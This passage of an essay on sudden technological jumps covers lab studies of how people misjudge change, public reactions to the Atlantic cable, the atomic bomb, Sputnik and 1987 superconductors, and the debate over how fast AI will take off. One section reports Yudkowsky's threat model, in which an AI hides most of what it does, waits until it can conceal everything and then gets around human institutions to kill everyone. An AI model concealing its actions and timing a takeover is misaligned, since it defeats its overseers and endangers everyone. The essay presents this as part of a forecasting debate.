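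Players can learn that lesson much more easily in some conditions than in others. For each of two conditions, Li and colleagues took the amounts that would have earned the most in one round and applied them to the other rounds. In the condition with clear signals, those amounts earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80. In the noisier condition, they earned an average of only 22 cents and lost 64 cents in the worst case, so a player who learned from that round would have been misled.

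Other researchers have found system neglect in tasks that look more like business. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) had people forecast from time series. Participants overreacted to their forecasting errors when the environment was relatively stable and underreacted when it was relatively unstable, and their performance suffered more in the stable environment. In *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) studied how people set prices when a shift might be coming. According to Li and colleagues, they found a similar pattern whether the shift was good or bad for the person setting the price. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to tasks with coloured balls, though these are still laboratory tasks.

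### From urns to technology

The participants in these experiments knew every number they needed and earned more for better answers, but they still misjudged change in a predictable way. Ignorance of the facts is therefore not the only reason people make such errors. A forecaster who follows a technology has a harder job, because nobody has told them how often such trends break or what the data would look like after a break.

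This also makes it hard to say who is overreacting in a real case. Suppose one sensible forecaster starts with a 0.1% chance that a trend has changed and thinks a new record is five times as likely if it has. Another starts with 5% and thinks the record is 30 times as likely. After seeing the record, the first should put the probability of a change at 0.5% and the second at 61%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but they still disagree about whether the trend has changed. In the laboratory, Massey and Wu could call one of them wrong because they had chosen the true probabilities themselves.

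Massey and Wu's business examples show how hard it is to tell whether a shift is real. In the late 1980s a large American company saw Japanese manufacturers turning to X-rays for making computer chips, took this for a fundamental shift and moved significant resources into the method, but the shift did not come. The bicycle maker Schwinn took the mountain bike of the late 1970s for a fad, lost its dominance of the American market and eventually went bankrupt. Massey and Wu caution that knowing how such stories ended makes the correct reading of the early signs look more obvious than it was.

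The urn game also leaves out the kind of event AI Impacts mainly studied, a single record far above the trend, such as the George Washington Bridge. In the game, the computer switches once and the new process lasts, which represents a lasting change in growth rate. Somebody who has just seen a record like the bridge's has to judge whether it is a one-off or the start of faster progress, and Grace's rough count of past jumps is some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

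It is also unclear where technology belongs in Massey and Wu's table. Large breaks are rare, so most trends resemble the stable environments in which people tend to see changes too early. But some breaks are extremely clear. Anyone who knew the power of the first atomic bomb could see from that one example that chemical explosives were no longer the limit. System neglect makes its firmest predictions for noisy signals in a stable environment and clear signals in an unstable one. A clear break in a stable trend falls between those two cases.

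People who follow a technology can study what produces the data, as an engineer planning the second Atlantic cable could, while a player watching coloured balls has only the data. This can reveal a coming break before it appears in the data. But the students got clear results within minutes. A company or government may wait years to find out whether a trend really changed, and by then its people may have got used to the new pace.

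## How did people react to earlier jumps?

Reactions to the large jumps ranged from street parties to indifference, and the first reaction was usually a poor guide to what followed. Historians, pollsters and economists have provided good evidence about four cases: the Atlantic telegraph, the atomic bomb, the rocket that launched Sputnik and the superconductors of 1987. Pollsters found the public much calmer about the bomb and Sputnik than the newspapers suggested.

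### The Atlantic telegraph

Many people expected the telegraph to improve humanity. *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited* (Anderson, 2023) collects some of their predictions. Alfred Vail, who worked with Samuel Morse, thought it could have more moral influence than any earlier discovery, but that it would do enormous harm in the wrong hands. George Wilson, a professor of technology at Edinburgh, hoped it would bring peace by letting governments settle disputes before they grew into wars. Henry David Thoreau was less impressed, and suspected that people in Maine and Texas had nothing important to tell each other.

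New York celebrated the first Atlantic cable twice. On 17 August 1858, when the newspapers printed Queen Victoria's message to the President, the city fired cannon at daybreak and let off fireworks at City Hall that night. Sparks apparently got under the roof, and the fire destroyed the building's dome. *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration* (Burns) also reprints accounts of the official holiday on 1 September, when some 15,000 people marched in a procession more than four miles long. The jeweller Tiffany bought the leftover cable and sold short pieces for fifty cents each, according to Royal Museums Greenwich (2011).

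American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty Five Years Ago* reports that the Atlantic cable went dead on the day of the official holiday, while Royal Museums Greenwich dates its complete failure to mid-September. Public opinion turned quickly. People called Cyrus Field, the cable's promoter, a fraud, and the *Boston Courier* asked, "Was the Atlantic Cable a Humbug?" The suspicion was wrong but understandable, because the cable had been too slow to be of much commercial use.

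By 1866, after another cable had broken, the public had little confidence left, so the success that July came as a surprise. That surprise makes the event unusually useful to economists. If merchants did not expect the cable to work, they would not have changed their behaviour in advance, so it is more likely that the cable caused any sudden change afterwards. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used this to measure how faster news affected the cotton trade.

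Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, so they had to guess what English mills would pay when it arrived. Before the cable, their latest news from Liverpool was typically ten days old. Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers in both cities for 604 working days, covering the year before the cable and the year after.

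| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news from Liverpool | 10.0 days | 1.3 days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The price gap shrank by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. When demand rose in Liverpool, merchants now heard about it the next day and could send more cotton while the price was still high. Steinwender estimates the benefit at about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. Roughly three-quarters of that came from shipping cotton at better times, and the rest from shipping more of it.

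The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so trade might have been recovering anyway. But Steinwender found patterns that a general recovery would not produce. Before the cable, the weather made some steamships faster than others, and the price gap fluctuated less when the news was fresher. After the cable opened, it sometimes broke down for a few days, and prices in the two markets diverged again.

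Two days after the first message, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that the cable would tend to equalise prices. This forecast proved much more accurate than the hope that the cable would bring world peace, since France and Prussia were at war four years later. People also argued about what a telegram should cost. Within a few decades Western Union had a monopoly on American telegraphy, and critics wanted the government to take it over.

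### The atomic bomb

The cable's promoters had advertised their plans for years, but the Americans built the atomic bomb in secret. Most people had no reason to expect one in 1945, though H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs by 1914 and some scientists and novelists had written about atomic energy in the 1930s.

Within hours of the announcement that Hiroshima had been bombed, Americans were imagining the destruction of their own cities. *Fallout* (Boyer 1998), a historian's collected essays on America and the bomb, describes a map in the *Milwaukee Journal* that showed Hiroshima's rings of destruction drawn over Milwaukee. A woman near New York who had just given birth to her second son wrote that she had spent most of the week in or near tears. She felt flashes of regret at having brought children into such a world.

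But in opinion polls, about 85% of Americans approved of the bombing. Newspapers promised atomic cars and limitless power. By 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 companies with "atomic" in their names, including one that sold underwear.

In 1946 a committee of the American Social Science Research Council planned surveys of what the public thought about the atomic bomb. Interviewers questioned people in June and August, before and after the Navy tested two bombs on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reports that 98% of people had heard of the bomb, while a third could not say what the United Nations was for. Half said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

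The unworried half mostly knew the bomb was dangerous. Only about one in seven said there was no real threat, for example because nobody else could build one. They usually explained that worrying would not help, that they were busy, or that the problem was the government's. One man compared it to living in earthquake country, where nobody would lie awake every night. An apple picker said he earned a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed, so the bomb could come.

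More information did not necessarily change these attitudes. Most people who gave an opinion expected other countries to have the bomb fairly soon, but many of them still thought it made peace easier to keep, because other countries would be afraid of America. More than a third of the public expected the United States to develop a defence before anyone else had the bomb, reasoning that scientists who could invent it could also invent something to stop it.

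The tests themselves did little to change how people saw the bomb. *One Nation Underground* recounts that the first bomb missed its target and sank only a few ships, while the second was much more destructive. Many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk, but they still saw the bomb as unlike any other weapon.

Boyer seems to describe a more fearful public than Eberhart does. Boyer's evidence for the first days comes mainly from people who wrote something down, such as journalists, ministers and the worried mother, while Eberhart's comes from a broad sample of the public a year later. The fear may have faded in between, or most people may never have felt it strongly. Without a similar survey from August 1945, it is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

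Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb tried to keep the public afraid of it. They wanted people to support international control of atomic energy and thought only terror would overcome apathy. The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article by telling readers he was writing to frighten them. A *Reader's Digest* story the next year described an imaginary attack that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

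The scientists' campaign failed. After the first Soviet test in 1949, President Truman approved work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had taken part in the campaign, concluded in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated". They had learned to fear the bomb but not to see negotiation as the best protection from it, so many wanted more bombs. Boyer agrees that the campaign backfired, but he also blames Soviet policy and anti-communism, which could have produced much the same result on their own.

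Public concern about nuclear weapons rose and fell for decades, as people evidently got used to the bomb but could still be frightened by it. Concern rose in the mid-1950s, when people learned that radioactive fallout from tests was getting into food, and this helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. It then fell until the early 1980s, when arms talks stalled and a large movement formed to freeze the number of weapons.

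### Sputnik and the missile

On 4 October 1957, a rocket of the same type as the Soviet R-7 missile put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Americans had been warned that satellites were coming, but six months before the launch, half of them had never heard of one.

The social psychologist Donald Michael collected the available polls, which he reviewed in *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion* (1960). He had already presented many of them to a seminar of officials, whose record survives as International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). His conclusion was that the public had stayed fairly calm:

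- Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised by the launch.
- In Washington and Chicago, half saw it as a blow to American prestige, and 60% thought that the United States would make the next great advance.
- In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union.

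Politicians reacted much more strongly. Senator Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress. President Eisenhower refused, and told a hostile press conference that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", as American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* recounts. Yet over the next year his government hurried to launch a satellite, founded NASA and signed a law to spend more on education.

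Less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch, the US Information Agency, which followed opinion abroad, described "near-hysteria in the United States" in an informal analysis that NASA has summarised. Michael thought officials had mistaken newspaper coverage for public opinion. The *New York Times* gave Sputnik an unusual three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. He thought most Americans' reaction was closer to the *Sentinel*'s, and said that any trauma was in Washington.

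Roger Launius, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution, also doubts that the launch shocked the public, according to SpaceNews. But he does find real fear among opinion-makers, some of whom thought a country able to launch a satellite could also hit America with a nuclear missile. The Soviets did not yet have the tracking equipment to do that, but Americans didn't know this.

The polls are patchy, since some covered only one or two cities and the questions differed. The journalist Samuel Lubell talked to people in New Jersey and suspected that their unconcern hid some misgivings. The public also seemed calm without being well informed. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months. In Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of heavy news coverage hardly changed that.

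Sputnik had a more lasting effect on how people saw the Soviet Union. Before the launch, people around the world commonly believed that the Soviets were far from challenging America's lead in science and technology. An American government analysis published by NASA called the change in world opinion the launch's "most significant and enduring result".

### The superconductors of 1987

Experts were the most excited about the superconductors because they knew which limit the new materials had broken. In March 1987, about 2,000 physicists tried to get into one session of a conference in New York. According to the American Physical Society, which organised the conference, about 50 speakers presented results and the session ended after three in the morning. Physicists still call the session the "Woodstock of physics". Dozens of research groups were already working on similar materials.

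The public heard about power lines that would waste almost no electricity and trains that would float above their tracks. Brian Schwartz, a physicist at the City University of New York, recalls speakers at the session forecasting "the energy deliverance of mankind". In July the American government held a two-day conference on commercial uses, with the Departments of Commerce and Defense among its sponsors (*Washington Holds First Federal Conference on Commercial Applications of Superconductivity*).

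Thirty years later, Schwartz found that few practical uses had followed, although engineers had learned to make superconducting wire and had tested prototypes. The new materials are brittle ceramics. Researchers could easily make small samples, but power companies need long, flexible wires. Magnetic effects inside the material can also stop it from superconducting.

People were right to be excited about the discovery of superconducting ceramics in 1987, though they forecast its uses badly. The ceramics set a temperature record, but power companies also needed strength, length and a reasonable price, and progress on those was much slower. In 1866, by contrast, merchants needed faster news, and the telegraph cable delivered it to exchanges where they already read telegrams every day. They could use it immediately without inventing anything else.

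### Whose reactions do we know about?

All four cases are famous partly because people reacted to them, so they can't show how people usually react to a jump. They probably make strong reactions look more common than they are, because indifference leaves almost no record, while a parade leaves engravings, souvenirs and a city committee's accounts. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about the George Washington Bridge or the height reached by the Paris Gun.

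The same problem exists within each case. If historians had only newspapers and politicians' speeches, they might easily conclude that Sputnik terrified America. There were no opinion polls in 1858, so the crowds on Broadway may be as misleading about the rest of the country as the headlines were in 1957. The crowds are good evidence that many New Yorkers enjoyed a holiday, but much weaker evidence that Americans in general cared about the cable.

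### How does change become ordinary?

One way to study how people get used to change is to see when they stop talking about it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) did this with the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. Using more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016, they measured how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week. They compared this with the local temperature and with how unusual that temperature was for the place and time of year.

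People posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual, but they posted less if the same temperature had also occurred in the previous few years. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. This is a shifting baseline, in which the standard of comparison moves with the thing being judged.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a temperature rises by *a* degrees every year, and people compare it with the average of the years from two to eight years ago. The middle of that period is five years ago, so:

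perceived change = 5*a*

If the climate warms by 0.05 degrees a year, the weather always seems a quarter of a degree too warm to people, even after a century and five degrees of warming. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections. Projected temperatures kept rising throughout the century but rarely departed much from what people would by then consider normal.

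If people judged technology the way they judge weather, a jump would seem remarkable for only a few years. A metric that jumped once and then stayed level would seem fully new for two years. After five years, four of the seven years in people's baseline would include the jump, so it would seem less than half as large. After eight years, it would not seem new at all. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has shown that people's baselines for technology and weather are the same length.

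People can also get used to a change without coping with it. Moore and colleagues used software to rate the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative even after people had begun to mention the weather less. A drop in how much people talk about a change is therefore weak evidence that it has become harmless.

The way people learn about a change can make it seem more or less sudden. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed people a graph of either a town's average temperature each winter or only whether its lake had frozen. Both graphs reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had had a larger effect.

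Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the lake group would have had about a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group. The effect is clear but moderate, and many people would have given the same answer with either graph.

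Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below −1°C, and this average rises steadily from −4°C to 1°C over fifty years. A graph of the temperature slopes gently, but the lake freezes every winter for the first thirty years and then never again, which looks like a sudden break. Real winters vary, so there would be a period with some frozen and some ice-free years in between. Liu and colleagues' follow-up experiments with 398 people, together with a computer model of the participants' judgments, suggest that yes-or-no data seem more dramatic because they create this illusion of a sudden shift.

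Technological "firsts" are also yes-or-no data. Aircraft range grew for years, but whether a plane could cross the Atlantic nonstop changed from no to yes on a single day in 1919. Someone who followed only the famous firsts would see a series of breaks, while an engineer who followed range and speed would see much steadier progress. Liu and colleagues studied climate, but the same illusion could explain why people remember so many inventions as sudden even though AI Impacts found no jump in the underlying metric.

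People may also like a change more once it takes effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after three expected changes. San Franciscans became less opposed to a ban on plastic water bottles once it had begun. Smokers in Ontario played down how much a new ban on smoking in some outdoor places had affected them, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably after his inauguration than before.

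Laurin's explanation is rationalisation, the habit of finding reasons to accept whatever has become reality. The comparison covered only a few days, so people had little time to discover that a ban was less annoying than they had feared. Many of the people Eberhart interviewed reasoned similarly, saying there was no point in worrying about a bomb they could not control. But she had no measurement from before August 1945, so her survey can't show that anyone's attitude had improved.

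It is less clear what this means for technology. A law takes effect on a fixed date and applies to everyone, whereas most inventions spread gradually, and people can ignore them for a while. Attitudes can also get worse again. Bostonians who cheered the cable in August 1858 could read in September that it might be a hoax, and people who had accepted nuclear weapons in the 1970s marched against them in the 1980s.

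### Does fast change overwhelm people?

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that people can adapt only so fast. He used the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation caused by "too much change in too short a time". He thought the pace of modern life was already pushing many people past their limits, causing them to fall ill, make worse decisions or withdraw from the world around them.

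The reactions to the four jumps offer little support for this as a description of the general public. The bomb was the largest and most frightening of them, yet a year later half of Americans said it did not worry them at all. Michael's polls after Sputnik show a public that was curious, proud and not very well informed, but hardly overwhelmed. Some people were deeply distressed in August 1945, but the surveys don't show how many still were a year later.

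Most of Eberhart's unworried people openly accepted that the bomb was dangerous. They had decided that they could do nothing about it, which was fairly reasonable for someone like an apple picker in 1946. Their calm therefore doesn't seem to be denial, which Toffler listed among the ways people fail to cope with change. Toffler could still call calm a symptom of future shock, but if both panic and calm count as evidence for it, it is hard to see what reaction would count against it.

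A stronger defence of Toffler is that these cases barely test his claim. He was mainly concerned with changes that pile up in people's own lives, such as new jobs, new homes and broken relationships. Part of his evidence came from medical studies in which people who went through more of these changes in a year tended to fall ill more often. People can easily stay calm about a jump that doesn't change their own lives, and a satellite overhead did not make most Americans move house or learn a new trade.

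The cotton merchants come closer to a fair test, because the cable changed their daily work. News that used to arrive by ship now came every day, and they had to act on it before their competitors did. As a group they adapted within a year, and the trade grew. But they were experienced traders who stood to profit from faster news. Steinwender's data also cover only prices and shipments, so they would not show whether some merchants failed to keep up and went out of business.

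## Is there reason to expect AI to jump?

In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump around the arrival of AGI and found none of them convincing. The group started from the view that large jumps are rare in every technology, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one from AI. Many people who had thought about the question disagreed, so the group still called it open, and Grace added that she was probably missing something.

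The group had confirmed only about five jumps at the time and later found many more. The larger count means a jump in AI would be a little less surprising, but treating AI as special still requires separate arguments.

### The human brain as a precedent

Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet only humans build power stations. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain made such a difference, a small change to an AI system might do the same. One version of the argument is that if human brains are mainly larger ape brains, running an AI on more hardware could bring disproportionate gains.

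AI Impacts replied that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering, and early humans may have been only slightly better than other apes at surviving and reproducing. Engineers who wanted scientific ability from the start could probably have built a chimpanzee-sized brain that did science badly, then improved it. Humans may also owe their success less to individual cleverness than to language, which lets a group keep and share its inventions. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they came near AGI.

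The argument would be much stronger if researchers showed that individual humans far surpass apes at something evolution was selecting for, and that this advantage explains human success better than shared culture does.

A related argument is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, which somebody could discover in a single step. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, which is some reason to think the algorithm is simple. But people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. If today's deep learning is the algorithm, developers mostly need more hardware, and progress would normally be gradual. AI Impacts wanted evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

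### High starting points, uneven skills and thresholds

The first example of a new technology can start high on some metric. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a smaller one first. Perhaps the first AGI will start high on a more important metric. AI Impacts doubted this, because people have usually already made progress on important metrics by other means. An AI with some new trait that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in an old metric, such as how much profit a company can make from its resources. The group would have changed its mind if history showed that valuable technologies tend to start high. Korzekwa's later cases mostly show the opposite, since the first versions were usually terrible.

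A stronger argument for expecting jumps is that AI's skills are uneven. A self-driving car can replace a driver only when it is good enough at every part of driving, so the date depends on its weakest skill. By then it may be several times better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety could leap when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that the same thing should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet jumps are rare. It added that people can use a machine's strong skills before it can replace them, as drivers do when a computer plans their route. But the group admitted that this second reply does not cover every skill. For example, a driver cannot use a computer's speed while steering by hand.

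Smooth progress could also bring a sudden gain in usefulness when it crosses a threshold. A slowly improving boat suddenly becomes more valuable once it can reach the next island, just as aircraft suddenly set transatlantic records once they had the range. AI Impacts replies that if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, gun makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump, but usefulness per dollar would hardly change.

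This reply assumes that the makers know where the threshold is. Developers of AI often don't, according to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They can forecast a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by extending a straight line. But to learn what perplexity corresponds to a given skill at chess, they have to build the model and test it. If no one can foresee a threshold, they can't spend money in advance to reach it, and the leap in value may be real.

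Developers can also copy a finished AI system onto many computers at once. But this is true of any software, and a new program is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces. So copying is unlikely to create a jump, though it can make one larger.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, and thinks it would already transform the world. He also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train a less capable AI that would still transform it.

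Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes 23 years.

He explains the gap between humans and apes much as AI Impacts does. Abrupt changes are common in features that nobody is trying to improve, and evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness. Developers will be trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more smoothly. He responds similarly to the argument about the feedback loop, saying that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it.

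### Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt one

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated that essay in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every advance has precursors but denied that they need to have much effect. A reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that did, and it was of little use to anyone. No earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions. An AI with 95% of the technology might likewise have far less than 10% of the impact.

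Yudkowsky argues that the human brain is evidence of what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a limited number of genes to an ape, and the resulting brain, useful for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, could also do nuclear physics. He concludes that a small change can bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one. He also points to AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go although it contained little new technology.

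He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months, and an AI that can build houses still needs planning permission. He expected growth to stay near its trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around human institutions, at which point he expected the AI to kill everyone.

Some thresholds in his account come from incentives. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, and a reason to act once it can hide everything, so a smooth improvement in concealment could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

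### Where do they disagree?

Both men expect weaker systems to come first, and extremely fast change to follow once AI far surpasses people. They disagree about how much the last systems before that point will be able to do, and how much of it the world will let them do. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so Christiano's test is unsettled.

That test could also mislead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that gradual technical progress can appear suddenly in economic data. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Although AI's growth rate stays the same, total growth would be about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth.

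Yudkowsky's view is harder to test in advance than Christiano's, because Yudkowsky expects precursors and expects them not to matter. Useful early systems support Christiano's view but are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. Even years of smooth progress would not refute Yudkowsky's view, though this does not make it wrong.

Which view is right affects what people can usefully prepare. Astral Codex Ten explains that, on Christiano's view, there would be time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring in governments, but many competing companies and states would determine the outcome and nobody would be fully in control.

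*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes two events that the word "takeoff" can cover. A sudden emergence is a jump from systems of little consequence to AGI. An explosive aftermath is a rapid transformation of what AI can do once AGI exists. Either could happen without the other. Christiano rejects sudden emergence but expects something like an explosive aftermath, while Yudkowsky expects both. The record of past jumps is mainly relevant to emergence, and the feedback loop is mainly relevant to the aftermath, unless it starts before AGI arrives.

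### How the feedback loop works

In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed arguments for expecting AI to jump. The argument about AI improving AI has gained the most evidence since. The group objected that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast or far enough to dominate events. It said it would take the argument more seriously if there were strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or quantitative models that predicted one. Researchers have since built such models and begun to measure the loop.

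In the simplest version, AI does all the research, and better software does it proportionally faster. Each time the software doubles in quality, the speed of research doubles too. But the next doubling also needs more work, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. If each doubling needs *w* times as much work as the last one, then:

time for next doubling = (*w* / 2) × time for last doubling

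Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *w* is 1.5, the next takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. In theory, the software would double infinitely many times within four years, so in practice it would reach some limit. If *w* is 3, the next doublings take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though the loop still helps.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about nuclear reactors. Over 10,000 generations of neutrons, a chain reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, and grows by about as much if each is 1.001 times as large. But a threshold like this doesn't have to show up as a jump. The second doubling takes 11.4 months if *w* is 1.9 and 12.6 months if it is 2.1, so an observer could easily miss the difference at first.

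Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, modelled such a loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that, once AI could do all AI research, better software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

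### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The loop has already started, though people are still part of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

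OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents also did much better at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, than at writing the code that runs finished models for users, where they succeeded 25% of the time.

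These differences matter because the work that AI cannot do may hold back everything else, as OpenAI itself expects. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating half of research would make it twice as fast, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. Steady automation could therefore bring modest gains for years and enormous ones near the end. This is the most plausible form of the argument from uneven skills. The real gains would be smaller, because AI takes time to work and experiments need computers. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

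OpenAI's task figures do not show how much faster its models are improving, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the speedup at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

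Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when a conclusion depended on redacted material.

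### Can AI do the creative part of research?

A lasting loop would need AI that can choose good experiments as well as carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight AI research tasks. A model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote all the code, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

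Their main metric is how much less computing time a model needs to reach the same score as the expert:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But in the same runs, the quality of their final results relative to the expert's doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break in the trend.

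Even on the faster metric, this is a change in growth rate, not a jump. At the new rate, the metric doubles three times in nine months, which would have taken 42 months at the old rate. That puts the models less than three years ahead of their old trend.

The tasks were also easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The best human experts measured how much results varied between runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. One leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

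None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The models tuned known methods, combined them or, less often, modified them. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so a task with 40 hours of computing time may be a poor test of whether AI can invent.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, in case a model had proposed something new and then dropped it. They found no inventions there either. They think models have improved mainly by getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, and that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

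AI models also lag behind human researchers in choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

Forecasts depend strongly on these abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing model of AI progress, assuming that the recent trend would continue and that unmeasured skills would improve as fast as measured ones. The probability that better research judgment alone would make progress accelerate without outside help rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

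They also extended an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on a general index of AI capability raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated only about 9%. When Jaffe and Sherburn added better choice of experiments to the model, the loop sustained itself across most of the plausible range, provided that AI did all the research. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the loop sustained itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

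METR's findings have led some observers to expect full automation soon. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* but said that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

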